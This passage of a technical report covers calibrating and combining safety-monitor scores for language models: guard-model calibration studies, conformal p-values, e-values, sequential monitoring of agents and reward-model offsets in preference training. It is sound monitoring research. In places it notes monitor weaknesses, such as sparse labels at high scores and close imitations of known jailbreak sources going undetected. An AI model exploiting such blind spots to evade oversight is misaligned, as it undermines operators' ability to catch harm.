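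The correction again assumes that only the proportions of the two classes change, while the distribution of scores within each class and the meaning of "harmful" stay the same. A shift within one class is enough to make the correction wrong. Suppose a guard gives high scores to a fifth of harmless questions about weapons and to no other harmless requests. If such questions make up 1% of harmless cases in the calibration set but 5% in real traffic, high scores become five times as common among harmless cases, and the true likelihood ratio for a high score is a fifth of the estimate.

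Guard models seem to be sensitive to shifts of this kind. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreak prompts by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, had a calibration error of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. The groups contained only 69 and 45 responses, and they may have differed in their share of harmful responses, a difference that a base-rate correction could handle. It isn't possible to tell from the published errors how much of the gap came from that difference and how much from a change in the scores themselves.

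### Measuring calibration

Four measures are common. For case i, pᵢ is the stated probability of harm and yᵢ is 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if not. The last column shows the result for a useless monitor that gives every case in a balanced set a probability of 50%, or a likelihood ratio of 1.

| Measure | Definition | Useless monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Average of −[yᵢ·ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)·ln(1 − pᵢ)] | 0.693 |
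| Brier score | Average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² | 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between stated and observed frequency across bins, weighted by bin size | 0 |
| Log-likelihood-ratio cost | ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over harmful cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over harmless cases] | 1 |

Log loss and the Brier score penalise the useless monitor, despite its perfect calibration, because they also reward separating the classes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split both measures into three parts: miscalibration, the information lost in reducing a case to one score, and the uncertainty that remains even with all the available information. A calibration map can reduce only the miscalibration. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have 10%, while the model gives every case 50%. Its Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0 for miscalibration, 0.16 for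 lost information and 0.09 for the remaining uncertainty.

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. One harmful case assigned a probability of zero makes it infinite. The overall figure also does not show whether the problem is poor calibration or poor separation.

**The Brier score** never exceeds 1, which makes it more stable, but errors among very small probabilities barely change it. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that gives every case a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent. The squared error is also nearly the same for predictions of 0.001 and 0.00001, although the odds differ by a factor of 100.

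Expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. It can also hide errors that differ by class. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators on balanced sets. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.37 overall, but 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, because it flagged almost everything. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error of the five models ranked, 0.13, but missed 54% of harmful items.

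The average error over all cases may also be a poor measure of the error in the cases on which an operator acts. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) makes this point about systems that act on every case scoring below a threshold, where the risk depends on the error within that group. The same applies to monitors that let low-scoring replies through.

**The log-likelihood-ratio cost**, written C_llr, comes from speaker recognition. It gives the two classes equal weight, so the share of harmful cases in the test set does not affect it. A value above 1 means that the likelihood ratios are worse than no evidence. C_llr equals the log loss in bits on a balanced set, so it is insensitive to differences that matter for rare events. For a harmful case, a likelihood ratio of 100 adds a loss of 0.014 and a ratio of 1,000 adds 0.001, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000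 these ratios give probabilities of 9% and 50%. McCarthy and colleagues therefore also plot a related measure across a range of prior odds.

A regression can supplement these measures by showing the direction of an error. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which turns police crash reports into probabilities, fits a logistic regression of the true labels on the logits of the stated probabilities. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With the intercept fixed at 0, the regression is the same calculation as temperature scaling, and its slope is 1/T.

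### Why the highest scores have the fewest labels

If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful exchanges. If the operator blocks or investigates exchanges above a score that only one harmless exchange in 1,000 exceeds, about ten harmless exchanges in the sample will also be above it. That leaves at most about 20 labelled cases for fitting the map in the range where the operator acts on the scores.

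If none of 1,000 harmless labelled cases scores above a threshold, the true share of harmless cases above it could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If half of all harmful cases score above the threshold, the likelihood ratio is then at least 0.5/0.003, or about 170. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that lower bound gives only a 14% probability that a case above the threshold is harmful. With 30,000 harmless cases and still none above the threshold, the ratio would be at least 5,000 and the probability at least 83%. McCarthy and colleagues cap their likelihood ratios for a similar reason, since a fitted curve can give extreme values where there are few data points to check it.

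Errors at the highest predicted probabilities barely change standard calibration measures. Suppose a monitor assigns a 0.99 probability of harm to its ten highest-scoring exchanges out of 10,000, and all ten are harmless. These errors add only about 0.1 percentage points to the expected calibration error.

An operator can get more from a fixed labelling budget by labelling every high-scoring case and a random 1% of the rest, then counting each case in that random sample 100 times. This keeps the base rate correct and improves the estimates for high scores. It helps less with missed harm, because harmful cases with low scores remain hard to find. Adding synthetic attacks increases the number of harmful cases, but the likelihood ratio will be wrong if real attacks score differently from synthetic ones.

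### Guard models in 2024

In an October 2024 study of nine guard models, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts (14.4%) and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses (11.4%).

WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%, which is hard to explain by overconfidence. If the F1 is for the unsafe class, accuracy was at least 86.6%, so at most 13.4% of verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more than that share to the calibration error. The rest would have to come from correct verdicts with low confidence, but WildGuard's confidence is usually above 90%. The calibration error is still a warning about unfamiliar prompts, though it may partly reflect how the researchers calculated one of the two numbers.

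Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors without retraining the guards. They fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other datasets. They also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. This method divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for an empty input, here a single space. The table shows average calibration errors, in percent, for five of the guards.

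| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

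Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards on responses, but usually by three points or less. Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards that classify prompts, but made seven of the nine worse on responses.

Contextual calibration divides a classifier's probabilities for each prompt by its probabilities for an empty prompt, which can increase error. WildGuard gave the empty prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt and raises a 5% probability of being unsafe to 91%. On two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, this cut WildGuard's error to 0.2% or less. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe, the error rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. Treating the high "safe" probability as bias is also questionable, since an empty prompt is harmless.

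Labels from the same source as the test data made more difference. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 100 cases from WildGuardMix's training data, the first Llama Guard's calibration error on that benchmark's test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% for the temperature fitted on XSTest. The error remained large, probably in part because the guard missed 61% of harmful prompts while raising false alarms on only 2% of harmless ones. Temperature scaling cannot correct such a lean towards "safe". The intercept in Platt scaling could, but Liu and colleagues did not test that method.

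### Newer guard models

Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guards on seven benchmarks held out from their own guard's training. The table shows average results for five of the guards.

| Guard | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (2026) | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (2024) | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
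| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (2025) | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Both 2025 guards had higher calibration errors than the two from 2024. One measure is not enough to judge a guard. Llama Guard 4 has a moderate calibration error, but its log loss is far above the 0.69 that a monitor would get by giving every case 50%, which suggests it made some extremely confident mistakes.

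The lower errors in this table do not prove progress since Liu and colleagues' study. Llama Guard 3's error on the ToxicChat benchmark was 14.5% in that study and is 7.7% in this table. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran it, prepared the data or calculated the error. It is therefore safer to compare guards within one study than across two.

Temperature scaling has looked much more effective in recent tests where the calibration and test cases came from the same source. Hu fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which means the models were very overconfident. Scaling cut their calibration errors by factors of 2.8 to 6.0. Four dedicated guards started with lower errors, averaging 0.13 on benchmarks without known overlap with their training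 data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, one temperature reduced the label-only guard's error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Hu also compared two ways of measuring a general-purpose model's confidence in its verdict. For all six models, asking the model to state its confidence from 1 to 10 gave lower calibration errors than using its token probabilities. The token probabilities were better at ranking cases by how likely the verdict was to be wrong. An operator with labelled cases can correct the calibration of the token probabilities and keep their better ranking.

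Calibration still gets worse when the data change. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* reports a calibration error of 0.034 for one model on the moderation benchmark WildGuardMix and 0.29 on SciDocs, a document-ranking task. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a guardrail's verdict is correct, using 13 datasets held out from training. The best-calibrated combination had an error of 0.206.

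Some developers try to build calibration into training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guards to be robust to changes in wording and finds them about as well calibrated as ordinary guards with temperature scaling, or better. *UniGuard* adds a calibration term to the training loss, which helps the guard's confidence threshold carry over to new data. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the guard decided 73% to 78% of cases by itself, a much larger share than without the term. A threshold that transfers helps in deciding when to get a second opinion, but the likelihood ratio for a given score could still have changed, and checking that requires labels from the new setting.

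## Comparable scales without examples of the event

Calibration maps need labelled harmful cases, and operators often have only a handful. They usually have plenty of ordinary traffic, and if harm is rare, a random sample of it is almost entirely harmless. An operator can run every monitor on the same sample to get each monitor's reference distribution, the spread of its scores on that traffic. A new score's position in its monitor's distribution measures how unusual the score is, and these positions can be compared across monitors, but they do not give the probability of harm.

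### Z-scores, min-max scaling and percentiles

| Scaling | Formula for a score s | What it makes equal across monitors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | (s − mean) / standard deviation | Mean and standard deviation | The same z-score can be rare for one monitor and common for another |
| Min-max | (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Range | Two extreme cases set the scale |
| Percentile | Share of reference scores below s | The whole distribution | All scores above the highest reference score look the same |

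Suppose the probe's logits on ordinary traffic have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. A logit of 2.0 then has a z-score of 3, which about one ordinary exchange in 740 would exceed if the logits were normally distributed. Suppose also that the guard model gives 0.97 to one ordinary exchange in 20 and 0.01 to the rest. A guard score of 0.97 then has a z-score of 4.4, so it looks more unusual than the probe's logit, even though 5% of ordinary exchanges get it. Without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, the operator can conclude from a positive z-score of z only that at most 1/(1 + z²) of cases score that high, which is 5% for the guard model's 0.97.

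Min-max scaling is even more sensitive to extreme scores. If the probe's reference scores run from −10 to 3, a logit of 2.0 becomes 0.92. Adding one exchange with a logit of 16 to the reference sample would reduce this to 0.46.

Percentiles avoid both problems because they depend only on the order of the scores. They still depend on the traffic used for comparison, since a question about explosives may be unusual for a general chatbot but routine for a mining company's. Reward model scores need a separate reference distribution for each prompt because their offset can differ between prompts.

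None of these scales gives a likelihood ratio, because the reference distribution covers only harmless exchanges.

### Converting outlier scores into probabilities

Researchers in outlier detection, which looks for cases that differ markedly from the rest, have tried to get probabilities from unlabelled scores. *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2011) proposes translating the scores of different detectors into values between 0 and 1, interpreted as probabilities of being an outlier. A survey, *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), describes two steps, neither of which may change the ranking. The first maps ordinary cases to about 0 and outliers to large positive numbers, and the second compresses the result into the range from 0 to 1.

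According to the survey, Kriegel and colleagues offer only generic hints about which mapping to use. However, *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) credits them with a specific proposal, the cumulative distribution function of a normal or gamma distribution fitted to the scores. This amounts to a smoothed percentile. If the scores follow the fitted distribution, 5% of cases get a value above 0.95 even when the data contain no outliers, so the values are not calibrated probabilities.

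Gao and Tan (2006) offer two methods in *Converting output scores from outlier detection algorithms into probability estimates*. One fits a sigmoid to the unlabelled scores. The other assumes that scores are exponentially distributed for ordinary cases and normally distributed for outliers, then estimates both distributions and the share of outliers together. Bayes' rule then gives each case's probability of being an outlier, but without labels this estimate depends entirely on the assumed shapes of the distributions.

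Suppose ordinary scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, while outliers make up 1% of cases and their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimated probability of being an outlier is 27% at a score of 5 and 73% at a score of 7, but only 3% at a score of 10. The normal distribution's tail shrinks faster than the exponential's, so the model gives the most extreme scores a low probability of being outliers. This breaks the rule that the conversion must preserve the ranking of the scores.

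Kriegel and colleagues point out that the usual fitting algorithm often classifies either every case or no case as an outlier. According to the ELKI data-mining software's documentation, in *Class MixtureModelOutlierScaling*, the method often fits the normal distribution to the ordinary cases instead of the outliers.

Outliers also distort the mean and standard deviation that an operator uses to detect them. If 99 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding a single score of 50 lowers the z-score for a score of 5 from 5 to 0.9. *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (2024) therefore uses robust estimators, which a few extreme values barely affect, and finds that they can improve the probabilities given to outliers.

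### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a new score and n reference scores,

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1).

If 9 of 999 harmless exchanges score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The guarantee is that a harmless exchange gets a p-value of α or less with a probability of at most α. It requires the new exchange to be exchangeable with the reference cases, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The proof takes two lines:

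1. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, where rank 1 is the most extreme.
2. Since p is the rank divided by n + 1, it is at most α only for the top α(n + 1) ranks, which together have a probability of at most α. (Ties can only raise p.)

With n reference cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), however extreme the score. An operator who wants at most one false alarm per 100,000 harmless exchanges therefore needs at least 99,999 reference cases. As with calibration maps, the monitor must not have trained on these cases. A few undetected harmful cases are less of a problem. If one reference case in 1,000 is harmful, p-values rise by at most about 0.001, so the monitor misses more harm but does not raise extra false alarms.

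The guarantee holds on average over possible reference samples. With 999 reference cases and an alarm at p ≤ 0.01, there is about a 7% chance that the sample in use gives a false-alarm rate above 1.5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) developed p-values whose guarantee holds for the particular sample. It also showed that ordinary conformal p-values for different test cases are positively dependent, because they all use the same reference data.

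The reference cases can also be harmful. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) calculates separate conformal p-values against each known source of jailbreak prompts to detect when a new source appears. The detector's power depends on how much the new source differs from the most similar known one, so a close imitation of an old attack is hard to recognise as new.

### Merging p-values

Suppose two monitors assign p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 to the same exchange. The merged value should also be a valid p-value, which means that a harmless exchange gets a value of α or less with probability at most α. Rules for merging p-values differ mainly in what they assume about the dependence between them.

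| Rule | Merged p-value | Valid when |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 0.0027 | The p-values are independent |
| Bonferroni: number of p-values × the smallest | 0.02 | Always |
| Maximum | 0.03 | Always |
| Twice the mean | 0.04 | Always |

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values. The product here is 0.0003, but this is not a p-value, because two moderately small p-values can also have a small product. For two independent p-values with product x, the combined p-value is x(1 − ln x), which is 0.0027 here. For K independent p-values with product x, −2 ln x follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom.

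If the second monitor is a copy of the first, Fisher's method counts the same evidence twice. An operator who raises an alarm at a merged value of 0.01 would get false alarms on 3.6% of harmless exchanges instead of 1%. Monitors that are similar but not identical cause a smaller error of the same kind.

The mean needs a factor of 2 because dependence between p-values can make their mean small too often. Suppose the first monitor's p-value is uniformly distributed. Whenever it is below 0.04, the second monitor's is 0.04 minus the first, and otherwise the two are equal. Each is a valid p-value alone, but their mean is 0.02 or less for 4% of harmless exchanges, when a valid p-value would be that low for at most 2%. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, cite an older proof by Rüschendorf that doubling the mean is always enough and that no smaller factor works in general.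 They show that e (about 2.72) times the geometric mean is also valid under any dependence.

With only two monitors, twice the mean is the sum of the p-values, so it is never smaller than the Bonferroni value or the maximum. Twice the mean is more useful with many monitors. If nine p-values are 0.02 and a tenth is 0.2, it gives 0.076, while Bonferroni and the maximum both give 0.2. The operator must choose the rule before seeing the p-values, because picking the smallest result afterwards invalidates the guarantee.

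### Several observations of one case

An operator may also have several scores from a single monitor, such as one for each turn of a conversation. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which users submit several photographs of one plant. For each candidate species, the method compares each photograph's score with the scores of known images of that species, which gives one conformal p-value per photograph. It rules out the species if the p-values are jointly too low.

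These p-values all use the same reference images, so they are not independent. But if the photographs are exchangeable with the reference images, the joint distribution of the p-values is known exactly. Fermanian and colleagues can therefore simulate the distribution of any combined statistic and set the threshold from it, without needing a more conservative threshold that would hold under any dependence. In a test on artificial data with ten classes, the method kept an average of 6.6 candidate classes with one observation and 3.6 with 20, while including the true class at least 90% of the time.

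Averaging the raw scores and comparing the average with the reference scores of single images failed because averages have a different distribution from single scores. The method had no guarantee, and in practice its lists of candidate classes grew longer with more observations. The same mistake could disable a conversation monitor. If harmless turns have independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold at the 99th percentile of single-turn scores is 2.33 above the mean. An average over ten turns has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so harmless conversations would almost never reach that threshold, and many harmful ones wouldn't either.

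Comparing averages with averages restores the guarantee but uses up reference data. Grouping 1,000 reference scores in tens leaves only 100 averages, so the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to about 0.01.

Fermanian and colleagues obtained their main results with photographs grouped at random within a species. When they used the groups that users had submitted, the images resembled one another so closely that the p-values were too similar, and the method ruled out the correct species more often than it should have. Majority voting, which keeps a species if at least half of the photographs support it, generally maintained its coverage but gave longer lists. Turns in a conversation are probably more like the users' groups than the random ones.

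### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average over harmless cases is at most 1. Large e-values are evidence against harmlessness because, by Markov's inequality, a harmless case has at most probability α of getting an e-value of 1/α or more. An e-value of 100 is therefore at least as strong evidence as a p-value of 0.01.

Likelihood ratios are e-values. Averaging P(score | harm) / P(score | no harm) over harmless cases cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of P(score | harm), which is 1. This remains true if the operator has no harmful examples and guesses how harmful cases would score. A bad guess makes the e-value less likely to detect harm, but doesn't increase false alarms as long as the distribution of scores for harmless cases is right.

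An operator can also convert a p-value into an e-value, for example with 1/(2√p). P-values of 0.01 and 0.03 become e-values of 5.0 and 2.9. There are two main ways to combine them:

- **Averaging** gives 3.9 and is valid under any dependence. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so the average of several e-values also has an expected value of at most 1. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that no rule that treats all the e-values alike gives a higher result than the average whenever the result is above 1.
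- **Multiplying** gives 14.4 but needs a condition on the order of the evidence. Each e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it. The expected product then cannot rise above 1 at any step. Independent e-values meet this condition, but copies do not. If an e-value is 20 for one harmless case in 20 and zero otherwise, its average is 1, but multiplying it by a copy of itself gives an average of 20.

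Converting p-values to e-values loses a lot of evidence. The product of 14.4 guarantees a p-value of only 0.07, while Fisher's method gives 0.0027 if the p-values are independent. E-values are more attractive when the monitor produces likelihood ratios directly, or when the operator does not know in advance how much evidence will arrive.

### Raising an alarm at any time

A monitor that checks a conversation after every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each turn gives an independent p-value and the monitor raises an alarm whenever one is at or below 0.01, 63% of harmless conversations with 100 turns will trigger at least one. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee for p-values requires a fixed sample size.

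An operator can multiply sequential e-values together and check the running product after every turn. Suppose the e-values for five turns are 2, 0.5, 4, 5 and 6. The running products are 2, 1, 4, 20 and 120, so a threshold of 100 would trigger an alarm after the fifth turn. Ville's inequality guarantees that at most 1% of harmless conversations will ever reach 100, however long they last. If the operator stops each conversation as soon as its product reaches 100, the average final product across harmless conversations is still at most 1. If more than 1% of them had reached 100, that average would be above 1.

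The condition on sequential e-values is hard to meet in real conversations. Suppose a chemistry student asks harmless questions, and every turn gets a p-value of 0.05 because of the topic. Each p-value converts to an e-value of 2.24, and after six turns the product is 125. Multiplying the e-values counts every turn as new evidence, although the later turns added none.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) handles this dependence by modelling the whole sequence of scores. It monitors AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, using a verifier model to score each step. After every step, it uses a logistic regression fitted to labelled runs to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. If these likelihood ratios were exact, an alarm raised when the ratio reached 1/α would be valid.

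Because the estimated ratios contain errors, Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold from successful runs. They record the highest ratio in each run and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This needs no failed runs, but limiting false alarms to 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 successful ones. The table shows results on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%.

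| Method | False-alarm rate | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, threshold of 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, threshold close to 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, threshold from successful runs | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |

The last method uses no examples of failure. It kept false alarms well below the target but caught less than half as many failures as the method above it, which had learned from failed runs. Labelled failures therefore greatly improved detection but were not needed to limit false alarms.

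Calibrating the verifier's scores did not control false alarms either. If 30% of runs succeed, a verifier that gives every run a 30% probability of success is calibrated, but flagging runs with probabilities below 40% would flag every successful run.

The later *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that a single threshold on the raw score, set using labelled safe outputs, was competitive with E-valuator's sequential test on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, and raised its correct alarms earlier. The version of E-valuator with a threshold of 1/α exceeded its false-alarm limit for one of the two models in the mathematics test, at targets of 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues had found that E-valuator stopped failed runs sooner than a raw-score threshold. Part of this disagreement may come from how the two papers measure speed. Schirmer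 and colleagues count only the failures that each monitor catches, so a monitor that catches additional failures late looks slower.

### Unusual scores and harmful ones

The main objection to all these scales is that they measure how unusual a score is among harmless cases, while the operator usually wants to know how probable harm is. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is harmful. A guard model flags one exchange, and a novelty detector, which responds to unfamiliar text such as a rare language, flags another.

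| Monitor | P-value | Harmful exchanges that score at least as high | Probability of harm at such scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.02 | 90% | 4.3% |
| Novelty detector | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The novelty detector's p-value is 20 times smaller than the guard model's, but its exchange is no more likely to be harmful than a random one. The guard model's exchange is 43 times more likely to be harmful than a random one, so an operator who sorted exchanges by p-value would review the wrong one first.

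A p-value does set an upper limit on the probability of harm if the operator knows the base rate. Even if every harmful exchange scored at least as high as the new one, the likelihood ratio for scores that high would be 1/p. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of harm among exchanges scoring that high is therefore at most 4.8% for a p-value of 0.02 and at most about 50% for a p-value of 0.001.

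Scales of unusualness are enough when the operator's decision depends on the number of alarms. Suppose reviewers can check about 150 of a day's 100,000 exchanges. Flagging exchanges with p ≤ 0.001 produces about 100 false alarms a day, plus however many harmful exchanges the monitor catches, and the operator can plan for this without any examples of harm. The scales are not enough for deciding whether to block a user, because the operator must weigh the consequences of a mistake against the probability of harm. But reviewers' verdicts label high-scoring cases, and the operator can eventually use them to fit a calibration map in the range where labels are hardest to find.

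## Putting reward models on a common scale

An operator can rank most monitors' scores against ordinary traffic, but a reward model needs a separate reference distribution for every prompt. Researchers have worked on this problem mostly to train language models, not to monitor them. Their solutions also help an operator compare scores from two reward models, or from one model on different prompts.

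### The free offset in preference training

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a positive strength p, and people choose answer a over answer b with probability p_a/(p_a + p_b). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(a)) then gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over pairs in which a person chose answer a to prompt x. The loss stays the same if we add any function of the prompt, C(x), to every reward, because C(x) cancels from the difference. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, accordingly show only that such training can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant.

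The offset can mislead an operator who compares rewards across prompts. In this invented example, two reward models score two replies to each of two prompts, and the operator withholds any reply with a total below zero.

| Prompt | Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | Total with a different offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about medication | Careful | −3 | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| Question about medication | Careless | −4 | −2 | −6 | 2 |
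| Request for a poem | Good | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Request for a poem | Dull | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The rule withholds both replies about medication, including the careful one. In the last column, the helpfulness rewards for that prompt are 8 higher, and the rule withholds nothing. The two versions of the helpfulness model predict the same human choices, so preference data cannot show which to use.

Within one prompt, the reward models' offsets can't change how summed rewards rank the replies, but they can distort other ways of combining rewards. If an operator takes the lowest of several rewards as a cautious estimate, the offsets can determine which model's reward is lowest. The spread of raw rewards is also a poor measure of uncertainty, because offsets that differ by 5 can make two models with identical preferences appear to disagree strongly.

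Reward models also differ in scale, because the gap between the rewards for two replies depends on how much raters agree. If 95% of raters agree on which reply is more helpful, but only 70% agree on which is less harmful, the gaps are 2.9 and 0.8. Helpfulness then counts more than three times as much when the two rewards are added, although nobody chose that weight.

### The Gibbs form of a tuned policy

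Developers use reward models to tune language models, which they call policies. Tuning raises the average reward but penalises the policy π for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before tuning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. In these formulas β is the strength of the penalty, so 1/β plays the part of the inverse temperature. For each prompt, tuning maximises

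E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The solution is a Gibbs distribution weighted by the reference policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β·log Z(x). Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

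Suppose the reference policy gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1 the tuned probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and with β = 0.5 they are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. As with any Gibbs distribution, adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so the optimum of training with a raw reward, or a weighted sum of raw rewards, doesn't depend on the offsets.

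### How direct preference optimisation cancels Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so a developer can't calculate π* directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), avoids the sum by comparing two replies to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term β·log Z(x), so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

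r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β·log[π*(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] − β·log[π*(b | x)/π_ref(b | x)].

DPO substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing π* with the policy being trained. The loss for a pair in which people chose a is −log σ of the resulting difference. Computing this loss takes only the probabilities that two models assign to two texts, so the developer needs neither Z(x) nor a separate reward model.

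The trained policy still contains an implicit reward, β·log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which extends DPO to several objectives, restates the underlying result that any reward differs from one of this form only by a function of the prompt. The implicit reward has a definite offset, the one that makes Z(x) equal to 1, but it still doesn't measure absolute quality. If the reference policy's replies to a prompt are all equally good or all equally bad, their implicit rewards are all zero.

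*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* describes a drawback of relying on differences. Even when both replies in a pair are better than anything the policy currently writes, the loss pushes their probabilities apart and often lowers both. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Subtracting a baseline for each prompt

An operator can remove the offset by choosing a reference answer to each prompt and subtracting its reward, r_ref(x), from the reply's reward, r(x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)) is the probability that people would prefer the reply to the reference answer.

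If the reward model in the opening example had learned from judgements of harmlessness, the reply's reward of −3.1 could be compared with the reward for answering the same prompt with "I can't answer that". If that refusal's reward is −6.1, people would prefer the reply about 95% of the time. If it is −2.1, they would prefer the reply about 27% of the time, which is a reason to look at the reply more closely. Neither percentage is the probability of harm, because people may prefer a refusal for other reasons.

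When a canned answer is a poor baseline, the operator can use the median or another percentile of the rewards for sampled replies. To set a baseline for helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, sampled 64 replies to each prompt, trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and used the estimated 85th percentile.

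Subtracting the baseline did not improve the tuned model. The Gibbs formula predicts this, since an offset does not change the best policy. Baselines matter when rewards are compared across prompts or passed through a threshold or another nonlinear function.

### Adding log-probabilities of meeting each criterion

Wang and colleagues tune the policy to favour replies that are "good", meaning preferred to the reference answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reply given that it is good is proportional to π_ref(y | x)·P(good | x, y). The Gibbs formula produces this distribution at β = 1 if the reward is log P(good | x, y), so the transformed reward is

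u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The logarithm also makes addition meaningful. If each criterion has its own reward model, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. It is therefore the log-probability that the reply meets every criterion, provided that the judgements on the criteria are independent for a given prompt and reply. Wang and colleagues compare two replies like these:

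| Reply | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for harmlessness | Sum of raw rewards above baseline | Probability of meeting both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Uneven | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

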